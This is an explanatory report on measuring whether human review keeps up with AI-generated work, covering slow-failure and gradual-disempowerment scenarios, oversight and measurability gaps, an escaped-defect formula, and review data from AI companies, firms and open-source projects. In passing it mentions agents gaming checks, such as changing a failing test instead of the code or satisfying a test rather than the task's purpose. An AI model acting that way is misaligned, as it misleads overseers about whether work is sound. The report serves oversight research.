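# Indicators of whether human evaluation keeps pace with work delegated to AI

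## When AI work outgrows human checking

Delegated work is work whose content an AI system produces while people set the goal, check the result, or both. People who delegate work to an AI system usually keep some way to check it. For example, a programmer reads the code before it goes into the product, and a bank keeps the file behind a loan decision. As AI systems produce more, people can examine only a smaller share of the output, or must examine each piece less closely, and errors may accumulate even while the figures look good. Indicators of evaluation capacity could reveal this early. They include the share of the work that a person examines, the number of errors that get through, the time before anyone notices them, and how well experts judge AI output.

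This section uses an invented software team as its running example. In one quarter, the team's AI coding agents submit 1,000 changes to the product for review (called pull requests). Engineers read nine in ten of them before they go into the product, slowly enough to catch most of the faults. A year later the agents are better and submit 8,000 changes a quarter. The team has added reviewers, who read 4,800 of these changes, over five times as many as before, but they read faster and find fewer faults per change. The manager sees that output and review are up and faults found per change are down, but can't tell from these figures whether the product is better.

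Checking can also fail after a decision has been made. Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, reports an experiment on credit data in which a routine refresh of the model moved one applicant's score by 0.0092, just enough to cross the lending threshold. An auditor who has only the refreshed model cannot reproduce the original denial, and the new model's explanation does not account for it. Han uses the term "verifiability gap" for the shortfall between the evidence a delegated decision requires and the evidence the institution has kept. The gap does not depend on whether the decision was right, so a lender that is fair and accurate across its portfolio may still be unable to show why it turned down a particular applicant. The experiment was a laboratory demonstration and does not measure how often this happens at real banks.

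### The slow-failure scenario

The general worry predates coding agents. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, a researcher in alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), described a slower failure than the familiar picture of a machine seizing power by surprise. He argued that trial and error works very well for goals that people can measure over short periods. A campaigner can learn by experiment how to get Bob to vote for Alice. Such experiments won't help Bob find out whether Alice would bring about the society he wants, because for that he has to understand what he is doing. Machine learning makes the search for whatever scores well much more powerful, but it helps less with problems that require this understanding.

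People use proxies, such as profit for value to customers and the number of complaints for public safety. For a while they notice when a proxy goes wrong and fix it. Then the arrangement becomes too complicated for unaided human reasoning, and people hand the repairs to systems that also learn by trial and error and pursue something measurable. Complaints about crime go down, eventually because the police suppress them. Christiano thinks there may be no single point at which people agree that things have gone wrong. Some states may try to slow down, but they fall behind, and "appear to be prosperous" is one of the easily measured goals that the system pursues.

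In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion without assuming that any AI system misbehaves. They argue that economies and states serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions cannot run without human labour and cooperation. If AI systems replace that labour, the second reason no longer holds. Companies that keep strict human oversight are likely to lose ground to competitors that give it up, and AI labour will probably be too fast, large and complex for people to oversee closely anyway. In the milder version of the outcome, people stay rich in absolute terms, GDP grows, crime falls and public services become more efficient, but people lose control over decisions. They conclude that aligning each system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this.

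Both accounts describe what can be called "slow failure", a gradual loss of control in which measured results stay good while real results worsen unnoticed. Good measured results are weak evidence against slow failure because they are almost as likely when it is happening as when all is well. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that an organisation is failing in an ordinary, visible way, and that good figures are 95% likely if all is well and 10% likely if it is failing. After seeing good figures, the observer should put the chance of failure at about 3%. If the suspected failure is instead a slow one, in which good figures are 90% likely, the observer should still put it at about 19%. (These probabilities are made up, but the estimate will change little whenever good figures are about as likely with failure as without it.) Small visible failures are not a dependable warning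 either. Christiano observes that if people get good at fixing those early, they may never see a medium-sized one that would alert them to the larger problem.

Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, questioned the full-scale scenario in the comments on Christiano's post, arguing that its halfway states are unstable. People with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and undo most of the manipulation, while people who had lost the power to reverse course would go on to lose almost everything. Christiano granted that the interval might be brief, perhaps about a year, and said he expected people to avoid catastrophe in the median case. But he maintained that even after things had gone badly wrong, videos of what the systems were doing would still look fine to the people rating them, and the trouble would lie in facts too complicated for those people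 to follow. A later critique, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), objects instead that the gradual scenarios all assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while humans lose influence.

These objections concern how large a slow failure could become. They don't address the smaller case of a firm or laboratory where faults accumulate for several quarters while the figures look good, and that case is reason enough to want the indicators. Shulman's objection does matter when choosing indicators, because one that takes two years to change is useless if the window is a year.

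### The oversight gap

Christiano remarked that with very fast progress, the same problems would arise inside an AI laboratory rather than across the world. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) examines the automation of AI R&D, the research and engineering companies use to develop and improve AI systems. It defines an actor's oversight of a process as the extent to which the actor understands the process and exercises informed control over it to get the outputs the actor wants, for example by reviewing AI-generated work for errors.

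From this they derive three quantities. Oversight demand is how much oversight the process needs. Oversight capacity is the ability to provide it, which takes in expertise as well as hours of labour and monitoring tools. Achieved oversight is how much actually takes place. The oversight gap is demand minus achievement:

oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved

The subtraction leaves out reviewing capacity because an organisation with plenty of able reviewers can still leave work unread, either to save money or because nobody insists on reading it. Counting reviewers therefore gives an idea of what oversight the organisation could achieve, but doesn't show how much it does.

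Automation affects all three quantities, and the same change can often raise or lower them. When agents write the code and run the experiments, researchers have more time for review. But they may spend that time making the models more capable, which raises the need for oversight, or the company may decide it can manage with fewer researchers. Automation can also raise or lower legibility. AI agents leave logs, chains of reasoning and other traces that no human colleague would produce, and a company can monitor them continuously, which would be neither practical nor acceptable with staff. But the results may rest on unfamiliar mathematics, and researchers who no longer write code lose the hands-on knowledge that once let them spot mistakes.

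More capable AI systems may make fewer errors than people do, which would reduce the need for human checking. They may also make more, because of limited ability, sabotaged training data, or learning to satisfy the test instead of the purpose of the task. They can certainly produce more experiments, code and decisions per week, all of which need review. If AI progress speeds up, a single decision to train the next model could also carry higher stakes than it does today. Chan and colleagues draw a hopeful analogy with high-level programming languages, which let people write far more complex software than they could in assembly language, while the software still does roughly what they meant. Few programmers inspect what a compiler produces, and compiler bugs are rare. The analogy holds only to the extent that AI systems are similarly reliable, and compilers do a much narrower job.

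None of this shows whether the gap is growing or shrinking. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how often AI-introduced errors escape human review. The data do not exist, so they propose measurements, including later checks of how much AI-generated work proved defective. The gap also has no natural unit. People disagree about how much delay or expense extra oversight is worth, so Chan and colleagues track changes in demand for oversight rather than its absolute level.

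Capacity includes understanding, which deserves more attention than the word "resources" suggests. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) use "oversight" more narrowly, for governance and for checking after the fact, and keep "control" for limits that operate before or during use. Their basic requirement for oversight is the ability to detect failures, which depends on understanding. Without that understanding, a person who approves the machine's decisions provides only the appearance of oversight. Their example of AI systems that change code in a complex product is close to the invented team. Tests can examine such changes, and a formal proof can sometimes guarantee them, but Manheim and Homewood do not think humans can meaningfully oversee them in real time, because often even the active developers do not understand what a change will affect.

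Reviewers miss faults because they make mistakes or because they lack the understanding to recognise a given kind of failure. This distinction matters for staffing because adding reviewers helps only with the first cause. If two reviewers each catch half the faults, and their mistakes are independent, together they catch three quarters. If neither would recognise a fault, the second reviewer adds another approval but no chance of catching it.

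### The measurability gap

A second gap, with a confusingly similar role, comes from economics. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model an economy on its way to artificial general intelligence, in which the scarce resource is people's capacity to verify what machines have done. They compare two shares of all tasks. Agent measurability, m_A, is the share that an AI agent can carry out for less than a human wage. Human measurability, m_H, is the share whose results a person can check for less than some verification budget. The measurability gap is the difference:

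Δm = m_A − m_H

In the model, the cost of checking a task is the expert's wage multiplied by the time it takes for the true outcome to emerge, divided by the expert's accumulated experience. A compiler error appears in milliseconds, so it costs almost nothing to verify. The outcome of a venture capital investment takes years to emerge, and whoever vouches for the investment remains responsible for it throughout.

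The gap, Δm, is a net figure, so it can mislead. Suppose agents can cheaply do half of all tasks and people can affordably check half, but only 30% of tasks are in both groups. Δm is then zero, even though 20% of all tasks can be done cheaply by agents but not checked affordably by anyone. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this. They identify these tasks as the source of the danger and use Δm as a rough gauge of pressure.

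Chan and colleagues measure the oversight gap by comparing the oversight needed with the oversight achieved, so a firm that could afford every check but skips them has a gap. Catalini and colleagues instead treat skipped checks as the result of a low budget. A firm that bears little of the cost of failure budgets little for checking, so the task falls outside the set it can afford to check. They describe an end state similar to the slow-failure scenario, which they call the "Hollow Economy", where measured output booms while hidden debt accumulates.

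Catalini and colleagues write that they "demonstrate" that the gap is structurally widening. Their proof is sound, but the result follows from the cost curves they chose. In the core model, the cost of automating a task equals its difficulty divided by a quantity that grows with computing power, so as computing power grows without limit, the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply must approach 100%. The equation for the cost of checking includes human experience but not computing power. People gain that experience only by doing the work or practising it in simulation, and the model assumes that they do less of the work as agents do more. Under these assumptions, the gap widens unless someone intervenes, for instance by paying for practice or building tools that reveal errors sooner.

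The same holds for their warning about using AI to check AI. They expect the checking system to share the blind spots of the system it checks, and they model this as a penalty that they assume is large. Chan and colleagues, by contrast, list automated oversight tools among the things that could narrow the gap. Settling the disagreement requires measuring how strongly the errors of the AI worker and the AI checker are correlated, rather than assuming a penalty.

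Catalini and colleagues rely on other researchers' findings. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported in 2025 a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, concentrated where firms used AI to replace work rather than to support it. Beane found in 2019 that robotic surgery had pushed trainee surgeons into learning essential skills by unofficial routes. The employment figures are consistent with the claim that fewer juniors are getting a start, and the surgical study with the claim that automation can take away the practice people need to become experts. Neither study shows whether the next generation will be worse at checking AI work.

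### Counting the defects that escape

Both gaps are useful concepts but hard to measure from logs. An organisation can at least try to estimate a cruder quantity, the number of errors that get through. A defect is a fault in an output that a competent evaluator with enough time would want corrected. Review is the examination of an output, before use, by a person other than its author. An escaped defect is a defect in an output that went into use, whether a reviewer missed it or nobody reviewed the output.

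Let N be the number of outputs and p the share that contain a defect, counting at most one defect per output for simplicity. Let c be review coverage, the share of outputs that a person reviews, and d the detection probability, the chance that a review finds a defect that is present. There are N × p defects in all. A share c of them sits in reviewed outputs, and reviewers find a share d of those. The rest escape:

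escaped defects = N × p × (1 − c × d)

The invented team now gets its numbers.

| | Earlier quarter | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs (N) | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| Share with a defect (p) | 5% | 2.5% |
| Review coverage (c) | 90% | 60% |
| Detection probability (d) | 70% | 50% |
| Defects present | 50 | 200 |
| Defects found | 31.5 | 60 |
| Defects escaped | 18.5 | 140 |
| Defects found per output | 3.15% | 0.75% |
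| Escape rate (escaped share of all defects) | 37% | 70% |

Defects found per output fall by a factor of 4.2, while escaped defects rise more than sevenfold. Better work explains only about half of the fall, though the manager may well take all of it as a sign of quality. The agents' work is twice as good, which accounts for a factor of 2. The remaining factor of 2.1 arises because checking now catches 30% of all defects, down from 63%.

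The rate of escaped defects per output barely changed, though, going from 1.85% in the earlier quarter to 1.75% a year later. If the outputs were letters to separate customers, each customer would face about the same risk as before, and the sevenfold rise in the total would largely reflect the larger number of customers. Changes to a single product are different because the faults all end up in one place, where later work builds on them. The total is the better measure when defects accumulate or interact; otherwise, the rate per output is better.

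Getting back to 18.5 escaped defects would be hard. With 200 defects in 8,000 outputs, the team would have to catch about 91% of them. Reading every change at the old standard of 70% would still let 60 through. Alternatively, the agents could improve enough for the present level of checking to suffice, but then only about one output in 300 could contain a defect, compared with one in 20 earlier.

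An organisation would need to correct some simplifications in the formula. It counts a misspelt label and a corrupted database as one defect each, and it assumes that reviewers pick outputs without regard to risk. Sensible reviewers check the risky ones first, and if the 60% that they read contained 90% of the defects, escapes in the later quarter would be 110 instead of 140. The formula underestimates escapes if reviewers check the short, easy changes and approve the long ones without checking them.

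The more serious difficulty is that the manager knows only N, the 60 defects found and, with decent records, c. Sixty defects in 4,800 reviewed outputs is 1.25%, which equals p multiplied by d. If reviewers still catch 70% of the defects in the outputs they check, p is about 1.8% and 83 defects have escaped. If they catch 50%, 140 have escaped, as in the table. If the agents have not improved and p is still 5%, reviewers are catching only 25%, and 340 have escaped. All three situations produce the same review log. A count of defects found therefore cannot distinguish better work from weaker checking, and a longer series of counts does not help, because p and d can keep changing together. Someone has to measure d another way, because the reviewers' records do not include the defects they missed.

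## How much is reviewed, and how closely

Review coverage (the share of outputs that someone other than the author examines before use) looks like the easiest quantity in the formula for escaped defects to get from ordinary records. The manager of the invented team can count the changes that went into the product and calculate what share of them someone other than the author approved. But the result depends on the unit the manager counts in and what he or she accepts as an examination.

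To allow for different units, give each output i a weight w_i, and let r_i be 1 if another person examined the output before use and 0 if nobody did:

coverage = Σ(w_i × r_i) / Σ w_i

Coverage is the share of outputs reviewed if every output has the same weight. Weighting outputs by their number of lines gives the share of code that somebody read, and weighting them by the harm a defect could do gives risk-weighted coverage.

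In its later quarter, the invented team's engineers read 4,800 of 8,000 changes. Suppose the changes they read averaged 50 lines and the ones they skipped averaged 200. Suppose also that 400 of the 8,000 changes affected payments, that engineers read 360 of those 400, and that the team counts each payment change as 20 ordinary changes.

| Unit counted | Reviewed | Total | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
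| Changes | 4,800 | 8,000 | 60% |
| Lines of code | 240,000 | 880,000 | 27% |
| Changes weighted by risk | 11,640 | 15,600 | 75% |

The risk-weighted figure is closest to what the manager wants to know, but it depends on a weight someone chose. If a payment change counts as 5 ordinary changes instead of 20, coverage drops to 65%.

Counting decisions can change the answer even more. A bank whose staff examine every update to its credit model has full coverage of updates, but its coverage of decisions is zero if nobody looks at the 50,000 applications the model decides after each update. The denial that the auditor in Han's experiment could not reproduce was one such decision.

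The share of work that counts as reviewed depends on the unit measured. *Are your dependencies code reviewed?* (2022) measured review coverage in updates to the outside packages that software projects rely on. Someone had reviewed all the new code in 11.0% of updates, some of it in 52.5% and none of it in 36.5%. So 63.5% of updates had some review, but the median update had review for only 27.2% of its code. Even these figures use a generous definition of review, since about 40% of the commits (individual saved changes) counted as reviewed qualified only because a second person had merged or committed them.

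### What counts as a review

Reviewers can also miss the important part of a change. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) studied 2,870 pull requests that altered instruction files, the plain-text files that set out how coding agents should work in a project. About 75% had some review by a person or an AI system, but only 41.8% had a comment on the instruction file, and 27.6% had a comment that raised a real concern about it. In a third of the pull requests, reviewers commented on the accompanying code but not on the instructions. The sample included only pull requests with at least one review comment, so the shares among all pull requests that alter instruction files are probably lower.

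A company's review coverage can rise or fall over the same period, depending on whether AI reviews are counted. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a mid-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Throughout, people approved about 50% of pull requests without writing anything, so almost all of the decline in human review was in reviews with written comments.

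An approval that arrives a few seconds after a reviewer opens a 400-line change should not count as an examination, because nobody reads that fast. But the reviewer may have read the change earlier on the author's screen, so it is better to report very fast approvals separately than to delete them. Suppose 1,200 of the team's 4,800 reviews were very fast approvals that found nothing. Coverage is 60% and the detection probability is 50% if they are included, compared with 45% and 67% if they are excluded. Reviewers catch 30% of all defects either way. A manager who took coverage from the approval log and the detection probability from a test of careful reviewers would multiply 60% by 67% and wrongly conclude that review catches 40%.

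It is also unclear who the author is when an agent writes the code. If an engineer asks an agent for a change and the agent submits it from its own account, the engineer's approval looks like independent review, but their reading of the same code would not count as review if they submitted it under their own name. The consistent rule is to treat whoever directed the agent as the author, since that person may have misunderstood the task.

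Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests from AI agents on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review, and a person took part in reviewing only about 16%. In projects where the sample also contained human-written pull requests, a person took part in reviewing about 30% of each kind, but what people did in those reviews differed. Commands to an agent, such as an order to fix a failing check, made up 26% of the human comments on the agents' pull requests and under 2% of those on the human-written ones.

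Review by another AI system should be reported separately from human coverage, because AI reviewers find different problems than people do. Yang and colleagues gave three coding agents the full project and asked them to review 446 of the pull requests, on which people had raised 1,912 concerns that the researchers had checked. Each agent recovered between 1.3% and 3.9% of the concerns, and together they recovered 6.9%. These reviews are unusually hard because no test can show whether an instruction is necessary or out of date. Yang and colleagues cite a benchmark in which single tools recover 20–32% of human concerns on ordinary code. In their own study, they also gave no credit for valid problems that only the AI reviewers noticed.

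Running several AI reviewers may help, but it is hard to know how much. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) describes an engineer's trial of four tools on 146 pull requests. Of the 617 suspect locations, 93.4% were flagged by only one tool. Osmani, a software developer, takes this as a reason to run tools that differ from one another, but he also warns that AI systems reviewing each other's work have correlated blind spots. The trial does not show whether these four tools share blind spots, because tools that flag different lines may still miss the same problems.

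Passing automated tests is not review either. Tests check the behaviour that somebody thought to specify, and an agent whose code fails a test may change the test instead of the code. In the formula, tests affect p, the share of outputs with a defect, because they remove some defects before a reviewer sees the change.

Some teams replace general reading with review by exception, in which a monitor flags unusual outputs and people read only those. Osmani recommends a similar approach, using sampling and spot checks instead of reading every pull request. Coverage is then the share of outputs that people open. If the invented team read only 400 flagged changes out of 8,000, its coverage would be 5%, however many the monitor had scanned. This could still be the better policy. If the flagged changes contained 60% of the 200 defects and engineers caught 70% of those, they would find 84, compared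 with 60 under the present arrangement. But to learn what share of the defects the monitor flags, the team would also have to examine changes it did not flag.

### How closely reviewers look

Review depth is how closely a person examines the outputs they review. Together with skill, it determines the detection probability. Research from before the arrival of agents suggests that reviewing code at all makes a difference. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) cites a finding by Bavota and Russo that unreviewed changes were more than twice as likely to introduce bugs, although careful projects may both review more and write better code.

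Logs don't directly show how closely someone reviewed a change, so organisations use proxies. Elapsed time is easy to record but includes the hours a change spends waiting. At the firm that He and colleagues studied, pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer from first human review to merge than comparable ones. Over the same period, the number of silent approvals per reviewer roughly doubled, so closer reading alone can't explain the extra time. The time a reviewer spends with the change open on screen would be a better measure, if staff accept the monitoring.

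The number of review rounds can rise because reviewers are more demanding or because the work is worse. Evidence also conflicts on whether AI-generated code goes through more rounds. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code, but He and colleagues found no difference within their firm.

Comments show that somebody engaged with the change, but a fall in comments is as ambiguous as a fall in defects found. Many comments contain no judgement. Yang and colleagues classed a third of comments on instruction files as hollow, mostly bare approvals by people and file-by-file summaries by AI reviewers. Comments can also understate how much attention reviewers paid. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a survey of 239 reviewers who ranked eight review activities by the time they spend on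 them. Writing feedback ranked 0.81 places lower for AI-authored changes, so some reviewers may be checking the work in ways that leave no comment.

Re-running an experiment or re-deriving a result is stronger evidence of close review, because the reviewer has to produce an answer that could differ from the original. But it takes far more work, and a reviewer can re-run code without understanding it.

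### Review in open-source AI projects

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) has the largest set of figures on both coverage and depth, though it mainly proposes oral examinations of the people responsible for AI research. It uses pull requests from 224 organisations on GitHub, covering all the public projects of 179 AI developers and the AI projects of 45 broader organisations. The data cover the first quarter of 2024, before agentic coding tools were in use, and the three quarters from October 2025 to June 2026. Each quarter has between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests.

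Bodkin and colleagues counted a merged pull request as reviewed if a person other than its author submitted a formal review within eight weeks of the pull request's creation. This rule could include reviews made after the merge, which the definition of coverage above would exclude. To measure depth, they took the pull requests that had a human review and counted the line-specific comments that people left per thousand lines changed. They capped these comments at 20 per reviewer on each pull request so that a few long arguments would not dominate. They also separated 42 "fleet" accounts that had merged 300 or more pull requests in at least one quarter.

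| Source of the change | Human review, early 2024 | Human review, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other accounts, no AI detected | 77% | 79% | 3.96 | 1.82 |
| Other accounts, AI detected | no such changes | 71% | no such changes | 1.44 |
| Fleet accounts | 49% | 20% | 1.8 | 0.80 |

Coverage of changes without detected AI use stayed near 80% throughout. Coverage of changes with detected AI use was lower by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but that gap depends on the weighting. The pooled rate counts every pull request equally, so projects with a very high volume dominate it. When Bodkin and colleagues averaged the projects' own rates, weighted by their number of core contributors, coverage was 78% for both groups in June 2026. The gap therefore seems to reflect the kind of project where AI changes are concentrated,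 rather than a general tendency to leave them unreviewed.

The review rate for the fleet accounts fell from about 50% to below 30%. Part of this drop came from projects that were not active throughout the study. In the 332 projects that were active throughout, the rate fell only to about 40%. Bodkin and colleagues defined these accounts by volume alone and did not classify what they submitted, so some of the unreviewed changes may be routine.

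Coverage was stable in the largest group, but fleet accounts' share of merged changes grew from 4.7% in early 2024 to 15.2% in the second quarter of 2026. Across all three groups, coverage fell from 76% to 69%, and merged changes without a human review rose from about 12,000 to 45,500 a quarter. The number of active projects in the data more than doubled over the same period, which explains much of the rise in unreviewed changes but not the fall in coverage.

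Undetected AI use makes the comparison between groups less certain. Bodkin and colleagues identified AI involvement from markers in the saved changes, the accounts of known agents and the branch names that some tools use. They found it in 17% of pull requests in the last quarter, but this is a minimum because some tools leave no marker and some projects erase the markers when they merge. If half of the "no AI detected" changes were AI-written, and people reviewed these at the same 70% rate as the detected ones, the review rate for human-written changes would be about 86%. The gap would then be 16 points instead of 8. But developers who use AI under their own names without disclosing it may get the same review as anyone else, in which case there would be little gap.

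### Whether reviewers pay less attention

By June 2026, comments per thousand lines had fallen to 46% of the early-2024 level for changes without detected AI use, and were at 36% of the same baseline for changes with it. Bodkin and colleagues call the decline "suggestive of reduced attention by human reviewers". Attention per line probably fell, but that does not mean reviewers did less reviewing overall.

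Among 337 regular contributors, the median amount of code submitted per quarter rose by 183%, to 2.83 times its earlier level. Comment density fell to 0.36 or 0.46 times its earlier level. Multiplying these figures by 2.83 gives 1.0 to 1.3, so the number of comments on a typical contributor's work may have held steady or grown by up to 30%. This estimate is rough because it multiplies a median for one group of people by a pooled rate for a much wider set of changes.

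Multiplying lines by comment density in the monthly figures gives about 54,000 human comments in the first quarter of 2024 and about 108,000 in the second quarter of 2026, excluding the fleet accounts. Over the same period, the average reviewed pull request grew from 366 to 626 lines, while the average number of comments on it fell from 1.45 to 1.14. Comment density therefore fell mostly because changes got longer, and to a lesser extent because reviewers wrote less about each one. Total comments doubled, but there were also more projects and presumably more reviewers, so the increase does not show that individual reviewers worked harder.

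Attention per line matters for escaped defects if each thousand lines contains as many faults as before. It matters less if the additional lines are repetitive or belong to machine-generated files, which the study also counted. AI reviewers may also have taken over some of the minor remarks that people used to make. In Yang and colleagues' data on instruction files, 19.0% of AI comments concerned spelling, layout or structure, compared with 2.8% of human comments. Bodkin and colleagues did not sort comments by content, so their figures cannot show whether people made fewer minor corrections or fewer serious objections.

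## What the data show about delegation and checking

Open-source projects publish their review records, but companies keep theirs private. Outsiders learn about private work from company disclosures, surveys, and the few independent researchers whom companies have given access to their logs. The researchers' log studies provide the strongest evidence, because their counts don't depend on anyone's memory or on what a company wants to publicise. A company's own figures may be just as accurate, but outsiders can't check them or fill in what the company left out. Surveys record what people say they do, and several of the best-known ones come from firms that sell tools for checking code.

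### What AI companies disclose

As of May 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic counts lines merged to production that it can attribute to Claude. It considers the figure conservative because its attribution has gaps and some of the remaining lines were generated automatically rather than written by people.

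The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since lines of code measure quantity, but more code also means more to review. If engineers share the reviewing evenly, someone who spent an hour a day reading colleagues' changes in 2024 would now need eight hours to read everything at the same pace. Anthropic acknowledges that human review has become a bottleneck, but it does not report how many changes a person reads or how long the reading takes.

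In one of its examples, Claude shipped over 800 fixes in April 2026 that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The drop in errors is good evidence that the fixes worked, but it provides no evidence about side effects elsewhere in the code. Knowing how many of the fixes the engineer read would help in assessing that risk.

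Anthropic has published one result about checking, but the checker is Claude, which now reviews proposed code changes before they merge. In a test on past changes, this automated reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. That is a real gain, because those bugs had passed every check in place at the time. But the test covers only bugs that caused an incident and were later traced. Anthropic also gives no false-alarm rate, and a reviewer that flagged a third of all lines at random would catch about a third of the bugs.

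The company's measure of quality also depends on Claude, which judges whether a coding session succeeded. A session counts as a success only if the agent clearly did the task without needing corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. However, users don't correct errors they miss, so some sessions with errors may be counted as successes.

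OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) counts working time instead of lines. It reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of one agent running, so for every 100 researchers working that day, agents ran for about 2,480 hours in total. Before June, agents ran for fewer hours than people worked. If each researcher now spent two hours a day checking, each hour of agent work would get about five minutes.

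Agent hours are a poor guide to how much there is to check. An agent may spend hours watching a training run, and a faster model finishes the same task in less time. OpenAI's term "researcher" covers anyone in its research organisation, including project managers.

The most informative figure in OpenAI's account is the share of successful tasks in which a person intervened. An AI classifier sorted researchers' tasks by how long a person would need for them and judged whether the agent succeeded. In the previous six months, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention, so people were paying attention to at least that share of them. For the rest, the classifier cannot distinguish successes that a researcher inspected and found sound from those that nobody opened. OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, where checking matters most.

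Both companies can describe delegation in detail. The median OpenAI researcher, for example, uses more than $600 of computing a day at list prices. On human checking, they offer only a remark about a bottleneck and a count of interventions. Companies that sell coding agents have an obvious reason to publicise how much work the agents do. Lack of data probably doesn't fully explain why they report so little about review, because a company that merges code through pull requests normally has a record of who approved what and could use it to calculate at least its review coverage.

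### Field studies of review load

He and colleagues did this for the mid-sized firm from the previous section, where review coverage was falling. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer told engineers to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. The firm shared its logs with the researchers but took no part in the analysis. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. To estimate the effect of AI tools, the researchers measured how each developer's output changed after they first used the tools, relative to developers at the firm whose AI use did not change in the same months.

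The firm reached its target in ten months. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. Under their strictest controls, He and colleagues attribute about a 1.5-fold increase to AI. They also checked whether developers had simply split their work into smaller pull requests, but the median pull request had grown from 35 to 61 lines.

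The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level because the firm had more developers and each produced more. The number of people reviewing rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer's load doubled. At the review rates for the start and end of the study (89% and 68%), people reviewed about 89 of every 100 pull requests before the increase and about 211 of the corresponding 310 after it. The number that no person reviewed therefore rose from about 11 to about 99, even though staff reviewed more than twice as many as before. This estimate is rough because the review rates and the volumes may not start from the same month.

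Closer review did not grow in the same way. The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, which suggests that reviewers had a fixed amount of attention to give, and the share of pull requests with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Coverage also fell for code not written by AI. Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, those the firm labelled as AI-authored were as likely as the others to get a human review. Similarly, the gap in open-source projects disappeared when Bodkin and colleagues weighted projects by their number of contributors.

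The firm's overall delivery times hide the delays that remained for pull requests that received a human comment. At the peak in 2025, the slowest tenth of all pull requests took at least 66 hours, and this figure then fell. For pull requests with a human comment, the same measure rose from 63 hours to a peak of about 114 and was still around 73 in 2026. The overall figure improved because fewer pull requests received human comments.

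He and colleagues call the firm's merge rate "essentially flat", although it fell from 91% to 85%, so the share of pull requests that did not merge rose from 9% to 15%. The share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, declined slightly. He and colleagues reasonably treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but neither measure can show that review still works. Lenient reviewers keep the merge rate up, and reverts reflect only the faults that somebody noticed and chose to undo. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times at the usage levels of April 2026, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. Without data from the firm's issue tracker, He and colleagues could not tell whether these fixes dealt with old faults or new ones.

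The firm had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so it may show where other companies are heading more than where they are now. Fiona Chen and James Stratton, two Harvard researchers, studied a much broader group of firms using data from Jellyfish, which sells software for measuring engineering teams. The sample covers 300 million work events from more than 700,000 employees at over 700 firms, from 2021 to March 2026, according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*. Chen and Stratton used GitHub activity and direct measurements of AI use to determine when each firm adopted AI tools. They then compared before-and-after changes across firms that adopted at different times, according to TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard*.

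After firms adopted coding agents, pull requests rose by 23% and the average time from submission to merge rose by 49%, from 7.03 to 10.48 days, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*. This is elapsed time, so it is a better indicator of the backlog than of how long reviewers spent reading. In a steady queue, the average number of items equals their arrival rate multiplied by the average time each one stays (Little's law). A typical firm would therefore have about 83% more pull requests open at any moment (1.23 × 1.49 ≈ 1.83).

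Chen and Stratton seem to contradict He and colleagues on how closely reviewers check code. Comments per pull request rose by 35%, and reviewers required changes on nearly twice the share of pull requests. The share of employees who review also rose by 14%. If that is a relative increase and employment held steady, each reviewer handled only about 8% more pull requests, far less than the doubling at the single firm. Reviewers with a slightly heavier load and worse code to read may well comment more.

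AI agents may have written some of the extra comments. By March 2026, they left 23.3% of all review comments in the sample. If the 35% increase counts comments by both people and AI systems, then pull requests that used to receive 100 comments from reviewers would now receive 135, about 31 from AI agents and 104 from people. Human commenting would have barely changed. The study by He and colleagues excluded comments by AI reviewers, so comparing the two studies requires excluding them from both.

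Jellyfish's own account of the research shows why it matters who summarises the findings. Jellyfish wrote, when presenting a preliminary version that covered 100,000 engineers at 500 companies, that its data and its customers' experience showed pull requests moving faster and cycle times shrinking. The later version found that agents lengthened the wait for a merge. The product, the period and the type of AI tool may all have contributed to the difference, but Jellyfish also has some interest in reporting good results because it sells productivity measurement to managers adopting AI.

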